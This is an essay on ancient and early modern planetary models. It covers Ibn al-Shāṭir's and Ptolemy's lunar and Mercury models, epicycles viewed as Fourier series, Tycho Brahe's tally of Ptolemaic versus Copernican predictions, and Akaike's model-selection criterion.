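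Roberts (1957) describes Ibn ash-Shāṭir's lunar model in *The Solar and Lunar Theory of Ibn ash-Shāṭir*. The deferent has a radius of 60 units and is centred on the Earth. It carries an epicycle with a radius of 6 units and 35 sixtieths, which carries a second epicycle with a radius of 1 unit and 25 sixtieths. The Moon travels around the second epicycle at twice the rate at which it gains on the Sun. At new and full moon, the second epicycle's radius points inward, so the two epicycles have an effective radius of 5 units and 10 sixtieths. At half moon it points outward, and the effective radius is 8 units. Since 8/60 equals Ptolemy's ratio of 5.25/39.4, the maximum displacement is again 7°40′.

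| | Largest displacement at new and full moon | Largest displacement at half moon | Greatest distance divided by least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single epicycle | 5°1′ | 5°1′ | 1.19 |
| Ptolemy | 5°1′ | 7°40′ | 1.91 |
| Ibn al-Shāṭir | 4°56′ | 7°40′ | 1.31 |
| Real Moon | about 5° | about 7½° | 1.14 |

Ptolemy's crank mechanism predicted the Moon's longitude more accurately than the single-epicycle model did, but predicted its distance much less accurately. An astronomer who checked only longitudes would have seen an improvement. That astronomer would also have had no reason to prefer Ibn al-Shāṭir's model to Ptolemy's, although observing the Moon's apparent width would have shown that Ibn al-Shāṭir's distances were more accurate.

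Copernicus, whose lunar model has the same design as Ibn al-Shāṭir's and almost the same numbers, did use that test. He objected in *On the Revolutions* that Ptolemy's theory would make the Moon's apparent width vary by a factor of two. Roberts found no evidence that anyone had translated Ibn al-Shāṭir's work into Latin, and left open whether Copernicus knew of it or reached the same solution independently.

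Ibn al-Shāṭir's model reduced the error but did not remove it. Its Moon varies in apparent width from about 29′ to 38′, roughly twice the real variation. As in the plain eccentric model of Mars, the circles produce all of the irregularity by displacement rather than partly by changes of speed, so they move the Moon too far in and out.

### Mercury's orbit as an epicycle

In Ptolemy's model of Mars, the large deferent represents Mars's orbit and the epicycle represents the Earth's. Mercury orbits inside the Earth's orbit, so in its model the deferent represents the Earth's orbit and the epicycle represents Mercury's. In both models, Ptolemy displaced the deferent's centre from the Earth and gave the deferent an equant, but he kept the motion on the epicycle uniform. This worked well for Mars, because its orbit is much more eccentric than the Earth's. Mercury's orbit has an eccentricity of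 0.206, the largest of any planet, but Ptolemy's model applied these refinements to the Earth's nearly circular orbit instead.

The deferent can include a fixed displacement that belongs to the epicycle, as it does for Mars. Mercury then moves around the Sun as in a plain eccentric model, with nearly the right directions but the wrong distances. At Mercury's nearest and farthest points from the Sun, the error in distance is 0.206 of the average distance, or about 0.08 AU. Seen from the Earth, which is outside Mercury's orbit, this error can put the planet 5° or 6° out of place.

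Carman and Recio, who traced the steps from Kepler's orbits to Ptolemy's circles, calculated that with ideal parameters the epicycle model of Mercury is wrong by as much as 7.5°, or 15 Moon widths, compared with less than 1° for Mars. Mercury is never more than about 29° from the Sun in the sky, so the error can reach about a quarter of that maximum distance.

### Mercury's two perigees

Ptolemy measured how far Mercury strays from the mean Sun in the morning and in the evening. The sum of the two angles is the apparent width of the epicycle, which is larger when the epicycle is closer to Earth. To his surprise, it looked widest at two places, each 120° from the apogee, rather than directly opposite the apogee, as in his models of the other planets. He concluded that Mercury's epicycle has two perigees.

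To fix this, Ptolemy added another crank. The centre of Mercury's deferent moves around a small circle at the same rate as the epicycle's centre moves around the equant, but in the opposite direction. As a result, the epicycle's centre follows an oval that brings it closest to the Earth at two points.

A real effect lies behind this. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and on the scale of the model its half-length is 23.22 units and its half-width 22.73. It therefore looks slightly wider broadside than from the end. A circular epicycle has the same width from every side, so the only way to make it look wider is to bring it closer. Carman and Recio interpret Ptolemy's crank as a crude transfer of the ellipse from Mercury's orbit to the deferent. By their calculation, however, the real effect requires moving the epicycle only 1 unit closer out of 60, and its centre is nearest opposite the apogee,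 not at the two perigees in Ptolemy's model.

Historians have mostly attributed this to poor observations, since Mercury is visible only near the horizon, shortly before sunrise or after sunset. *The Ptolemaic universe* describes the crank as a complicated device for reproducing erroneous data accurately, and Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 12* (2025) attributes the problem more to bad data than to the eccentricity of the orbit. Bad data explain the second perigee well, but they cannot explain the 7.5°, because Carman and Recio obtained that figure with ideal parameters. With better observations, Ptolemy would have avoided the false oval, but his model still could not have matched Mercury's motion.

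### The model Ptolemy ruled out

Ptolemy could have used a better model that still had a stationary Earth and only circles. As with Mars, the arrows for the two orbits can be added in either order with the same result. Ptolemy put the Earth's orbit first, as the deferent. If Mercury's orbit comes first, it becomes a small circle near the Earth that carries the centre of a much larger circle, on which the planet travels. Historians call this an eccentric model because the larger circle's centre is offset from the Earth.

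The order matters because it determines which orbit can have an equant. In the eccentric model, the circle for Mercury's orbit can have its own displacement and equant. The Earth's orbit is then the one with uniform motion about its centre, which causes little error. Carman and Recio found that the maximum error drops from 7.5° to 1.21° with optimized parameters.

Ptolemy wrote in Book XII of *The Almagest* that eccentric models were impossible for Mercury and Venus. The fifteenth-century astronomer Regiomontanus proved him wrong, but Carman and Recio know of no record that anyone then proposed such a model for Mercury. Ptolemy did not treat uniform motion on the epicycle as an absolute principle either, since he had given it up for the Moon to correct the errors at the octants. More than 6° of Mercury's error therefore came from a choice about which circle could have an equant, and he could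 not have discovered this by adjusting the numbers within his model.

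## Stacked circles and Fourier series

Ptolemy could have corrected his model of Mercury by adding circles, though not by adjusting its numbers. With enough epicycles, a model can follow almost any repeating path as closely as desired. Epicycles have a bad reputation because of this flexibility and because of a popular but false story that astronomers kept adding them to save a failing theory. Ptolemy's own models were far less flexible than an unrestricted stack of circles.

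### Circles as terms in a sum

A point in a plane has two coordinates, x and y. Mathematicians often combine them into a single complex number x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, because rotations then become easy to write. The expression e^(iθ), where e is the number 2.718…, equals cos θ + i sin θ. It represents an arrow of length 1 at an angle θ to the x-axis. An arrow of length r that starts at an angle φ and turns at a constant rate ω is therefore

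r·e^(i(ωt+φ)),

and its tip moves uniformly around a circle. If ω is negative, the arrow turns backwards. If ω is zero, it stands still, like the arrow from the Earth to the centre of an eccentric.

An epicycle adds a second arrow at the tip of the first, and an epicycle on that epicycle adds a third:

z(t) = r₁e^(i(ω₁t+φ₁)) + r₂e^(i(ω₂t+φ₂)) + r₃e^(i(ω₃t+φ₃)) + …

Each circle has three adjustable parameters: a radius, a rotation rate and a starting angle. If all the rates are whole-number multiples of one basic rate, the sum is a Fourier series, named after Joseph Fourier, who used such sums in the early nineteenth century to study heat flow. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* (Gallavotti, 2008) traces the comparison between epicycles and Fourier series to the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli in 1874.

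### The approximation theorem

Suppose that a point goes round the same closed path every T days, and that z(t) is its position on day t. Suppose also that the path has no jumps and that its length is finite. Then for any tolerance ε, however small, there is a number N such that the sum

c₋ₙe^(−2πiNt/T) + … + c₋₁e^(−2πit/T) + c₀ + c₁e^(2πit/T) + … + cₙe^(2πiNt/T), with n = N,

never strays further than ε from z(t). In Ptolemy's terms, c₀ is an offset and the other terms are 2N circles. Two of them turn once in T days, in opposite directions, two more turn twice, and so on. The tolerance applies at every moment, so the stack puts the planet in the right place at the right time as well as on the right path.

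There is also a recipe for the circles. To find the one that turns k times in T days, turn the whole motion backwards at that rate and take the average over one period:

c_k = (1/T) ∫ z(t) e^(−2πikt/T) dt.

The circle in question then stands still, while all the others keep turning and average out to zero.

Hanson (1960), in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, used the theorem against historians who blamed the failure of Ptolemy's astronomy on weak mathematics. His drawings showed planets on triangular and square orbits, built only from uniform circular motions. Several historians and philosophers who saw them suspected a trick. Hanson conceded that a finite number of circles always leaves slight ripples along the sides and rounding at the corners. But any visible square has lines of some thickness, and a finite stack of circles can keep the ripple within that thickness.

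If the planet travels along the sides of the square at a constant speed, the deferent turns once per circuit. The first epicycle has 1/9 of the deferent's radius and turns three times backwards, the next has 1/25 and turns five times forwards, and the one after that has 1/49 and turns seven times backwards. With a deferent and four epicycles, the path misses each corner by about 4% of the corner's distance from the centre. Getting within 1% takes about twenty circles.

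More elaborate shapes need more circles. *A primer on Fourier Series* (Dipierro, Pfefferlé and Valdinoci, 2025) draws the outlines of a lion and a rabbit with circles that make up to 40 turns per circuit. The web page *How Ptolemy's theory of epicycles can explain anything* gives another example, an orbit in the shape of Homer Simpson.

### Motions with two unrelated periods

A Fourier series requires a motion that repeats exactly, but Mars's motion as seen from the Earth does not. It depends on two periods, the 687 days of Mars's orbit and the 365¼ days of the Earth's. After 79 years the Earth is back where it started, while Mars has completed 42 orbits and gone about 1° further. An astronomer could treat 79 years as the basic period, with Mars's circle turning 42 times and the Earth's 79 times. The error in Mars's position along its orbit would then grow by about 1° every 79 years, reaching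 11° after 790 years.

The remedy is to keep both rates. Gallavotti calls a motion quasi-periodic if every coordinate has the form

x(t) = f(ω₁t, ω₂t, …, ωₙt),

where f returns to the same value whenever any one of its angles completes a full turn, and where no rate is a combination of the others with fractions as coefficients. With two basic rates, the sum of circles becomes

z(t) = Σ ρ_jk e^(i(jω₁+kω₂)t),

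where j and k run through all positive and negative whole numbers. Two rates can thus drive any number of circles. In the lunar model, if longitudes are counted from the mean Sun, the crank adds no new basic rate to Hipparchus's epicycle. It only adds circles that turn at combinations of the two rates already there.

Hanson extended the theorem to such cases. It holds for every motion that is "almost periodic" in the mathematician Harald Bohr's sense, which means that for any chosen tolerance, there are waiting times after which the motion repeats its whole course to within that tolerance. A finite stack of circles with unrelated periods can stay close to such a motion for all time.

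### A Kepler orbit in three terms

A real planet needs far fewer circles than a square. Let *a* be its average distance from the Sun and *e*, in italics, the eccentricity of its orbit. As before, *M* is the angle that grows uniformly from zero at perihelion. Without terms in *e*² and higher powers, Kepler's laws put the planet at a distance *a*(1 − *e* cos *M*) from the Sun, in the direction *M* + 2*e* sin *M*. Written as an arrow, that is

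*a* e^(i*M*) (1 − *e* cos *M* + 2i*e* sin *M*).

The cosine is half the sum of e^(i*M*) and e^(−i*M*), and 2i sin *M* is their difference. Multiplying out gives

*a*(−3*e*/2 + e^(i*M*) + (*e*/2)e^(2i*M*)).

The first term shifts the large circle's centre away from perihelion, the second is the large circle, and the third is a small epicycle that turns twice per orbit. At perihelion, where *M* is zero, the three terms add up to *a*(1 − *e*), the correct perihelion distance.

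The same circles follow from gravity. In *Copernicus's epicycles from Newton's gravitational force law* (2008), Sugon, Bragais and McNamara started from a circular orbit, disturbed it slightly and kept only the effects proportional to the disturbance. Newton's law then allowed only two corrections, an offset and a circle turning at twice the orbital rate, with the offset three times as long as the circle's radius. Copernicus had used exactly this arrangement for Mars, and it matches Kepler's orbit to first order. The paper lists a different first-order formula for Kepler's ellipse, with the same coefficients that Gallavotti prints, but those coefficients must be wrong because they put the planet at a distance of *a*(1 + 2*e*) at aphelion instead of *a*(1 + *e*).

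For Mars, *e* is 0.0934 and *a* is 1.524 AU. The view from the Earth requires one more step, which is to subtract the Earth's position. The reversed arrow points from the Earth to the Sun, so the subtraction adds a circle with a radius of 1 AU:

z = −0.214 + 1.524e^(i*M*) + 0.071e^(2i*M*) + e^(i*S*).

Here *S* is the direction of the mean Sun, measured from the direction of Mars's perihelion. The formula leaves out the Earth's eccentricity, which would add an offset of 0.025 AU and a circle of 0.008 AU.

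The 1 AU circle is Ptolemy's epicycle, and it produces the loops. The 0.071 AU circle corrects their lengths. In the middle of a loop, the formula has Mars moving backwards by 0.29° a day at perihelion and 0.39° a day at aphelion. Both values are within about 0.01° of the equant model's. The plain eccentric, which lacks the small circle, has Mars moving backwards much too fast at perihelion and too slowly at aphelion.

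### The equant as an infinite series

Ptolemy got this effect without adding a circle. In his model, the formula for the distance from the equant to the epicycle's centre contains a square root. Gallavotti observes that the Fourier series of such a root has infinitely many terms. Most of these terms are far too small to matter.

The table lists the sizes of the leading terms for Mars's orbit around the Sun, in units where the average distance is 60. Every column uses the modern eccentricity.

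| Turns per orbit | Kepler's orbit | Equant | Copernicus's circles | Plain eccentric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (offset) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, backwards | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The next new pair of circles in the equant's series has a radius of only about 0.00004 units. All these values follow from the displacement alone. Copernicus had to supply the small circle separately, and his result was practically the same. According to Gallavotti, the two models of Mars differ by about 4′ in direction as seen from the Sun. Both are within roughly 10′ of Kepler's orbit.

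Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, credit much of the equant's success to its agreement with Kepler's orbit at perihelion and aphelion, where ancient astronomers made many of their measurements. They also looked for a point around which a planet on a Kepler orbit moves more uniformly than it does around the empty focus. The best point is about *e*³ times the semi-major axis from the empty focus, or less than a thousandth of the semi-major axis for Mars, and the motion around it is hardly more uniform.

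### The legend of epicycles upon epicycles

According to the popular story, Ptolemy's successors kept finding errors and adding epicycles to correct them, until the system became too complicated to sustain. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stated that by the thirteenth century each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles. Other writers say the old system had 80 circles and Copernicus's had 34.

Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, tested the story that astronomers kept adding circles to Ptolemy's models. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, thirteenth-century tables that European astronomers were still using around 1500, and found that they rest on a purely Ptolemaic theory. Each outer planet has an eccentric, an equant and a single epicycle, and almost all the parameters are Ptolemy's own. Gingerich then used the tables to calculate daily planetary positions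 for three centuries. The results agreed so closely with the almanacs of Johannes Stöffler, the most successful of the early sixteenth century, that Stöffler must have used the same simple scheme. Gingerich adds that hardly any recorded observations survive from before 1450, so astronomers would have had little reason to add circles.

Copernicus did give the number 34 in an early sketch of his system. The historian Robert Palter traced the contrast with 80 to a book of 1898. For longitudes alone, Gingerich counts 15 circles in Ptolemy and 18 in Copernicus. Totals depend on what the historian includes, and Gallavotti, citing the historian Otto Neugebauer, gives 43 circular motions for Ptolemy's whole system. But no way of counting gives dozens of epicycles per planet. *A Modern Almagest* notes that Ptolemy never put one epicycle on another, and that about ten circles in a slightly corrected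 version of his system are enough to predict the Sun and the five planets to naked-eye accuracy.

Ibn al-Shāṭir and Copernicus both added a second, small epicycle, but they did so to remove the equant and the Moon's crank, not to patch a growing list of errors. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) concludes that one or two extra epicycles could have made the models of the time as accurate as Tycho Brahe's observations. Judging by the table, the two would be the circles of 0.20 and 0.07 units. Adding them to Copernicus's model and trimming the deferent slightly leaves an error of only about 2′ as seen from the Sun.

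Hanson's theorem therefore describes what someone could have done with epicycles, and is little evidence of how Ptolemy worked. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 1* calls the claim that he was practising an early form of Fourier analysis "Good math, bad history." Ptolemy had no integral for finding the radii and no procedure for adding one circle after another.

### Fitting any path

A good fit from a free stack of circles is no evidence that the circles exist, because the stack would have fitted a different path just as well. Dipierro and colleagues give a formula that turns N equally spaced observations into N Fourier coefficients, and they trace it to Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on the orbits of asteroids. The resulting Fourier sum passes exactly through every observation, and the formula would fit N made-up positions just as exactly.

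In 1953 Enrico Fermi dismissed a calculation by his fellow physicist Freeman Dyson by quoting the mathematician John von Neumann, who had joked that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make its trunk wiggle with a fifth. People have since tried to fit the elephant with Fourier series. As Jin and Yuan (2024) recount in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, an early attempt needed more than 20 parameters, and a later one used four complex numbers, which amount to eight real parameters. Their own elephant, seen from the front, has four cosine terms.

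But this count is also generous. Jin and Yuan kept the terms with frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 8 and set the others up to 8 to zero, so they admit that the number of parameters could equally be eight. The curve also needs an average radius. They mention another construction that can draw any shape with a single parameter by encoding the drawing in hundreds or thousands of decimal places. The number of parameters is therefore an imperfect measure of flexibility, and this also affects statistical penalties on extra parameters.

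Ptolemy's model of Mars was much more rigid than epicycles in general. Once he had chosen its displacement, he could not adjust the small circle of 2.8 units separately, so the lengths of the loops could have come out wrong. A model of Mercury with the same kind of rigidity did fail, even with ideal parameters. The flexibility of epicycles therefore does not make his success with Mars trivial.

### Wrong rates and new territory

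Hanson's theorem starts from the complete motion, but an astronomer has only a stretch of it and has to work out from that how fast each circle turns. Suppose the astronomer observes Mars for three years and fits a Fourier series with a basic period of three years. With enough circles the fit can be excellent, except near the two ends of the record. But the series repeats every three years, so it forecasts that Mars will begin the fourth year where it began the first. By then the Earth is back in its old position, but Mars has gone round the Sun about 1.6 times, so the forecast is wrong.

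A smaller error in a rate takes longer to build up. If the rate of Mars's deferent is wrong by one arcsecond a day, which is 1/3600 of a degree, the planet's uniform motion is off by 1° after 3,600 days, or just under ten years. Mars averages about 1,890 arcseconds a day, so the rate is wrong by about one part in 1,890. After a month the accumulated error is only half an arcminute, too small for a naked-eye observer to notice.

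Long records keep the error in a rate small. If two positions 400 years apart determine the rate, and their errors add up to 20′, the rate is wrong by about 0.008 arcseconds a day. At that rate, the forecast takes another 400 years to drift by a further 20′. More accurate radii would not stop this drift, because a wrong radius only causes a separate error of limited size that comes and goes.

Two nearly equal rates are especially easy to confuse. The Moon returns to the same place among the stars in a little over 27 days, and to its greatest speed about a quarter of a day later. A model that used one period for both would look almost right over a single month. But the place of greatest speed moves around the zodiac in nearly nine years. After about four and a half years it is on the opposite side, and the model adds its correction of up to 5° when it should subtract it. The error can reach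 10°, or twenty times the Moon's apparent width.

A planetary model with the right rates has an advantage over many other forecasts because the same configurations keep recurring. Mars completes almost exactly 8 orbits in 15 years and 17 in 32 years. Gingerich plotted the errors for Mars in sixteenth-century almanacs and found that the same patterns recurred after those intervals in both the Ptolemaic and the Copernican ones. An astronomer with a few decades of observations has therefore seen most of the configurations the model must predict, including those it predicts badly.

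Stacked circles have limits even for planets. Gallavotti explains that the series astronomers used for planets that attract one another do not converge in general, as Henri Poincaré showed in the late nineteenth century. In the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov proved that when the disturbances are small enough, most choices of rates still give quasi-periodic motion. But other starting positions can lead to motions that no fixed set of circles will follow forever.

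A process that keeps moving beyond its past range does not repeat in this way. If a quantity grows steadily for ten years, a Fourier series with a ten-year period can match it closely except near the ends, but will then predict a drop back to the starting value at the beginning of the eleventh year. A good fit in the middle of the record does not rule out this error. Neural networks larger than any yet trained are also outside the observed range, so the same caution applies to extrapolating scaling curves, including the broken power laws that researchers fit to them.

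## Ptolemy and Copernicus against Tycho Brahe's observations

By the late sixteenth century, astronomers were extrapolating Ptolemy's models more than 1,400 years beyond his observations. They also had a rival theory from Nicolaus Copernicus, who proposed in *On the Revolutions* (1543) that the Earth and the other planets move around the Sun, but still built their paths from uniform circular motions. The Danish nobleman Tycho Brahe, the most accurate observer before the telescope, compared both theories' predictions with his observations for almost 37 years. His notebooks are the only extensive record of such comparisons to survive from that century.

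### From theory to daily positions

Calculating a planet's position directly from the circles takes trigonometry every time, so astronomers did most of that work once and published it as tables. The tables list how far each uniform motion advances in a year, a month or a day, and how large each correction is at a given angle. Some astronomers also published an ephemeris, an almanac of planetary positions calculated for each day.

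Ptolemy's theory reached sixteenth-century users mainly through the Alfonsine Tables. Astronomers in Toledo compiled them for King Alfonso X of Castile, starting from 1252. Copernicus's theory reached users through the Prutenic Tables, which the German astronomer Erasmus Reinhold published in 1551. According to Gingerich, Johannes Stadius was the first to use Copernicus's numbers for a major ephemeris, in 1556.

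A bad prediction in the notebooks may come from an error in the theory, its parameters or the arithmetic. For a lunar eclipse in November 1584, Tycho found the Prutenic Tables only 2 minutes off, but a prediction from Michael Maestlin's edition of the same tables missed by more than an hour and a half, which was worse than the Alfonsine Tables. Tycho also thought Stadius "more facile than accurate".

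### The tally

*Copernicus vs. Ptolemy, or, Today's Fact about How Science Evolves* (2014) quotes the physicist Frank Tipler, who used Tycho's notebooks to check the claim that Copernicus predicted no better than Ptolemy. Tipler counted 294 comparisons and found Copernicus ahead. A tally in the journal *Inference* covers 301 longitudes from 1564 to 1601. It counts predictions from the Alfonsine Tables as Ptolemy's and those from the Prutenic Tables or *On the Revolutions* as Copernicus's.

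Tycho made the first comparison of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's predictions with his own measurements on May 1, 1564, when he was seventeen. Ptolemy was closer for Venus and Saturn, and Copernicus was closer for Mars and Jupiter. All eight predicted longitudes were lower than the ones Tycho measured, by between 7′ and 3°6′, so part of the discrepancy probably came from his measurements. His later instruments were far better, and Gingerich puts his typical error at 2′ or less.

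Over the whole period, Copernicus was closer in 116 of the 148 comparisons for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For the Sun, Mercury and Venus, Ptolemy was closer in 84 of 135. The results for the Moon were nearly even, with Copernicus closer in ten comparisons and Ptolemy in eight.

Fifty-four of Ptolemy's 84 successes are for the Sun, and these have no bearing on whether the Earth moves. The line from the Earth to the Sun points the same way whichever of them travels around the other, so the solar comparisons test only the numbers in each theory. The remaining comparisons, for Mercury and Venus, split almost evenly, with 31 successes for Copernicus, 30 for Ptolemy and one tie.

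A count of successes ignores how large the errors were. The individual entries in the tally yield the following figures, where half of the recorded errors are larger than the median and half are smaller:

| Planet | Comparisons | Copernicus closer | Years in which Copernicus led | Median error, Ptolemy | Median error, Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 32 | 20 | 5 of 6 | 1°1′ | 29′ |
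| Venus | 30 | 11 | 2 of 9 | 38′ | 39′ |
| Mars | 59 | 51 | 13 of 15 | 3°0′ | 53′ |
| Jupiter | 43 | 35 | 11 of 16 | 1°1′ | 18′ |
| Saturn | 46 | 30 | 11 of 13 | 1°16′ | 11′ |

Tycho also compared latitudes, the planets' distances north or south of the ecliptic. Here Ptolemy did better on the outer planets and was closer in 84 of 132 comparisons.

### Were the two theories equally accurate?

These figures conflict with a common view among historians. Thomas Kuhn wrote in 1957 that the Prutenic Tables were measurably better than the old ones for most purposes. But in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that until Kepler the Copernican theory had "scarcely improved upon" Ptolemy's predictions. Gingerich reached a similar conclusion after comparing sixteenth-century ephemerides with modern calculations and finding that the errors for Mars reached about 5° both before and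 after Copernicus.

Gingerich looked at the largest errors, though, while the tally counts every night Tycho made a comparison. Tables can be more accurate on most nights and still have largest errors that are just as big. Gingerich also noted that Tycho's comparisons usually favoured Copernicus. "Scarcely improved" is therefore too strong a description of Tycho's record for the outer planets, although it fits Venus well.

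Kuhn and Gingerich disagreed about whether the errors in Ptolemaic astronomy amounted to a crisis. Kuhn called the state of the field before Copernicus a scandal, and he thought that scientists abandon a theory only after such a crisis. Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*, contrasts this with Gingerich's view that the supposed anomalies were a fiction of poor scholarship. Gingerich argued that if errors of 5° made a crisis, Copernicus left astronomy in a crisis nearly as bad. Errors also have to be noticed to cause a crisis, and the worst errors for Mars, which recur every 32 years, had apparently gone unnoticed for centuries before Tycho found them.

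### Mars in August 1593

Tycho was watching Mars because its distance, unlike its longitude, could show which system was right. In Ptolemy's cosmology Mars is always farther away than the Sun, but in Copernicus's it comes within about half the Sun's distance. Gingerich describes how Tycho tried to measure the distance by parallax, comparing Mars's position among the stars soon after sunset with its position shortly before sunrise. Astronomers of the time placed the Sun about twenty times too close, so they would have expected Mars to shift by several arcminutes. Tycho could have measured a shift that large, but the real one is well under one arcminute.

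In 1585 Tycho obtained a negative parallax for Mars, which is impossible at any distance. He suspected atmospheric refraction, which makes objects near the horizon appear higher, and drew up tables to correct for it. In 1587 the corrected result agreed with Copernicus, and he announced it in letters. He later discovered that the agreement came from an error in his refraction table and stopped mentioning it.

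When he returned to Mars in August 1593, he recorded these longitudes:

| | Longitude of Mars | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Copernican tables | 342°0′ | −4°7½′ |
| Tycho's observation | 346°7½′ | |
| Alfonsine tables | 351°26′ | +5°18½′ |

One prediction was eight Moon widths behind the planet and the other more than ten ahead, and both errors stayed about that large for weeks. By December 10, the Copernican error had shrunk to 15′ and the Alfonsine error to 1°24′.

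Copernicus's model of Mars has almost the same geometry as Ptolemy's, so with the same parameters their errors would have had the same sign and nearly the same size. Because the errors had opposite signs, most of the 9½° difference between the predictions must come from different parameters. This fits Carman and Recio's finding that the structural error for Mars never reaches 1°.

### Neighbouring nights and newer parameters

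Many of Tycho's comparisons are close together in time, and an error on one night usually persists to the next. Nearly half of the comparisons for Mars, 26 of 59, come from two runs of observations, in 1591 and 1593, each no more than two months long. For Saturn, the clustering favors Ptolemy. Of the 16 comparisons in which his table was closer, 15 date from February to April 1600, when both tables were off by about 40′ and his was never closer by more than 5′.

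A fairer method is to count each planet once a year and credit that year to whichever theory was closer more often. By this count, Copernicus leads in 35 of 44 planet-years for the outer planets, or 80%, compared with 78% of the single comparisons. Ptolemy still leads in latitude, with 21 of 34. Counting neighbouring nights separately therefore exaggerates the amount of evidence but does not change which theory leads.

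Even errors from separate years are not fully independent. The Alfonsine error for Saturn grew from 47′ in 1582 to almost 3° in 1591 and shrank to 40′ by 1600, so many entries reflect the same slow change. Tycho's record covers little more than one of Saturn's 29½-year orbits and three of Jupiter's.

A more serious difficulty is that the two sets of tables differ in their parameters as well as in their arrangement of the planets. The order in which the arrows are added does not affect a planet's longitude. If someone had put Copernicus's numbers into Ptolemy's circles, the tables would have kept the Earth still and predicted about as well as Copernicus's own. Ptolemy's numbers were very old by then, and a rate that is wrong by a fiftieth of an arcsecond a day produces an error of 3° after 1,450 years. Copernicus could use later observations to reset the rates and starting positions.

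The latitudes support this reading, because Copernicus's better arrangement did not predict them any more accurately. He kept much of Ptolemy's latitude theory, and even made the tilt of each outer planet's orbit oscillate in time with the Earth's motion, although the real tilts are practically constant.

Observations gave astronomers of the time a good reason to use the Prutenic Tables for the outer planets. Cyprian von Leowitz, a professor of astronomy, told Tycho as early as 1569 that Copernicus did better for these planets. The essay in Inference concludes that observations alone also gave astronomers enough reason to accept Copernicus's theory, but the longitudes gave no reason to believe that the Earth moves. The historian Ann Blair (1990) describes Tycho as an admirer of Copernicus who wanted more accurate observations and planetary models that followed from them more directly. Tycho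 rejected the moving Earth and devised his own Earth-centred system.

### The Sun's motion in every planet

Copernicus had another advantage, unrelated to the size of the errors. Ptolemy's theory contains the Sun's yearly motion six times, once for the Sun and once for each of the five planets. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, it sets the direction from the epicycle's centre to the planet. For Mercury and Venus, it sets the average motion of the epicycle's centre around the deferent.

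A model built from circles on circles doesn't require the planets' motions to be linked to the Sun's. Jupiter's epicycle arrow could turn once in 300 days, and Jupiter would then make its loops at any angle from the Sun instead of only around opposition. Ptolemy had to tie each of the five planets to the Sun by a separate rule, and his only reason for the connection was that the planets behave that way.

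If the Earth orbits the Sun, the yearly motions that observers see in the Sun and every planet all come from the Earth's own motion. The outer planets' loops must occur at opposition, when the Earth overtakes them. Mercury and Venus must stay near the Sun in the sky because their orbits lie inside the Earth's.

A moving Earth also fixes the relative sizes of the orbits. In *The Almagest*, an astronomer could double both of Jupiter's circles without changing a single longitude, and each planet had a scale of its own. If one of the two circles in every planet's model is the Earth's orbit, all the models must share a scale. Ptolemy's own ratios then give the planets' distances from the Sun in astronomical units:

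| Planet | Radius of epicycle (deferent = 60) | Implied distance from Sun (AU) | Modern average (AU) | Time for one orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22½ | 0.375 | 0.387 | 88 days |
| Venus | 43⅙ | 0.719 | 0.723 | 225 days |
| Mars | 39½ | 1.52 | 1.52 | 687 days |
| Jupiter | 11½ | 5.22 | 5.20 | 11.9 years |
| Saturn | 6½ | 9.23 | 9.54 | 29½ years |

For Mercury and Venus, the implied distance from the Sun is the epicycle's radius divided by the deferent's, and for the other planets it is the deferent's radius divided by the epicycle's. Planets farther from the Sun take longer to go round it, and the Earth, at 1 AU and one year, fits into the sequence. Copernicus called this a "sure bond of harmony", and Gingerich counts it among Copernicus's primary reasons for putting the Sun at the centre. Copernicus compared the older astronomy, whose parts had no fixed proportions, to a monster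 assembled from the limbs of different bodies.

In Gingerich's view, no new observation led Copernicus to his theory, and someone could have defended it centuries earlier. Copernicus needed slightly more circles than Ptolemy, so his calculations were no simpler. His theory did connect things that Ptolemy had to specify separately, but philosophers disagree about whether that counts as evidence.

### Akaike's criterion

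Ptolemy preferred simpler models as long as nothing "significant" in the observations counted against them, a rule Jones quotes in *Limits of observation and pseudoempirical arguments in Ptolemy's Harmonics and Almagest*. The word "significant" implies that a simpler model may be preferable even if it fits slightly worse, especially if observational error could explain the difference. Yet Ptolemy was reluctant to let simplicity override the data. He defended his very complicated latitude models by arguing that people cannot judge what is simple for heavenly bodies by comparing them with things on Earth.

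His rule doesn't specify how much accuracy to give up for a simpler model. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed an answer from statistics. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* recounts that they used a result the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973 to explain why simpler and less ad hoc theories tend to predict better.

A theory with adjustable parameters is a family of more specific theories, one for each setting of the parameters. The likelihood of a setting is how probable the observations would be if that setting were correct. Fitting the theory means finding the setting with the highest likelihood, L. If *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, Akaike's score is

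log L − *k*,

where log is the natural logarithm and a higher score is better. Under certain conditions, and with enough data, this score estimates how well the fitted theory will predict new data of the same kind.

The subtraction corrects for overfitting, which means fitting the random errors in the data along with the real pattern. Each parameter can follow those errors to some extent. On average, this raises the log-likelihood of the old data by ½ above what the best possible setting would give, and lowers that of new data by ½ below it. The theory's log-likelihood is therefore higher on the old data than on new data by an average of 1 per parameter.

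The Sun's motion shows how the criterion favors unified theories. Suppose that the Sun and the five planets really share one yearly motion. A theory that gives each of the six its own yearly rate and starting direction needs 12 adjustable parameters to describe this motion, while a theory with a single shared motion needs two. The ten extra parameters will raise the log-likelihood by about 5 by fitting observational errors, but the criterion subtracts 10 for them, so the unified theory scores about 5 higher.

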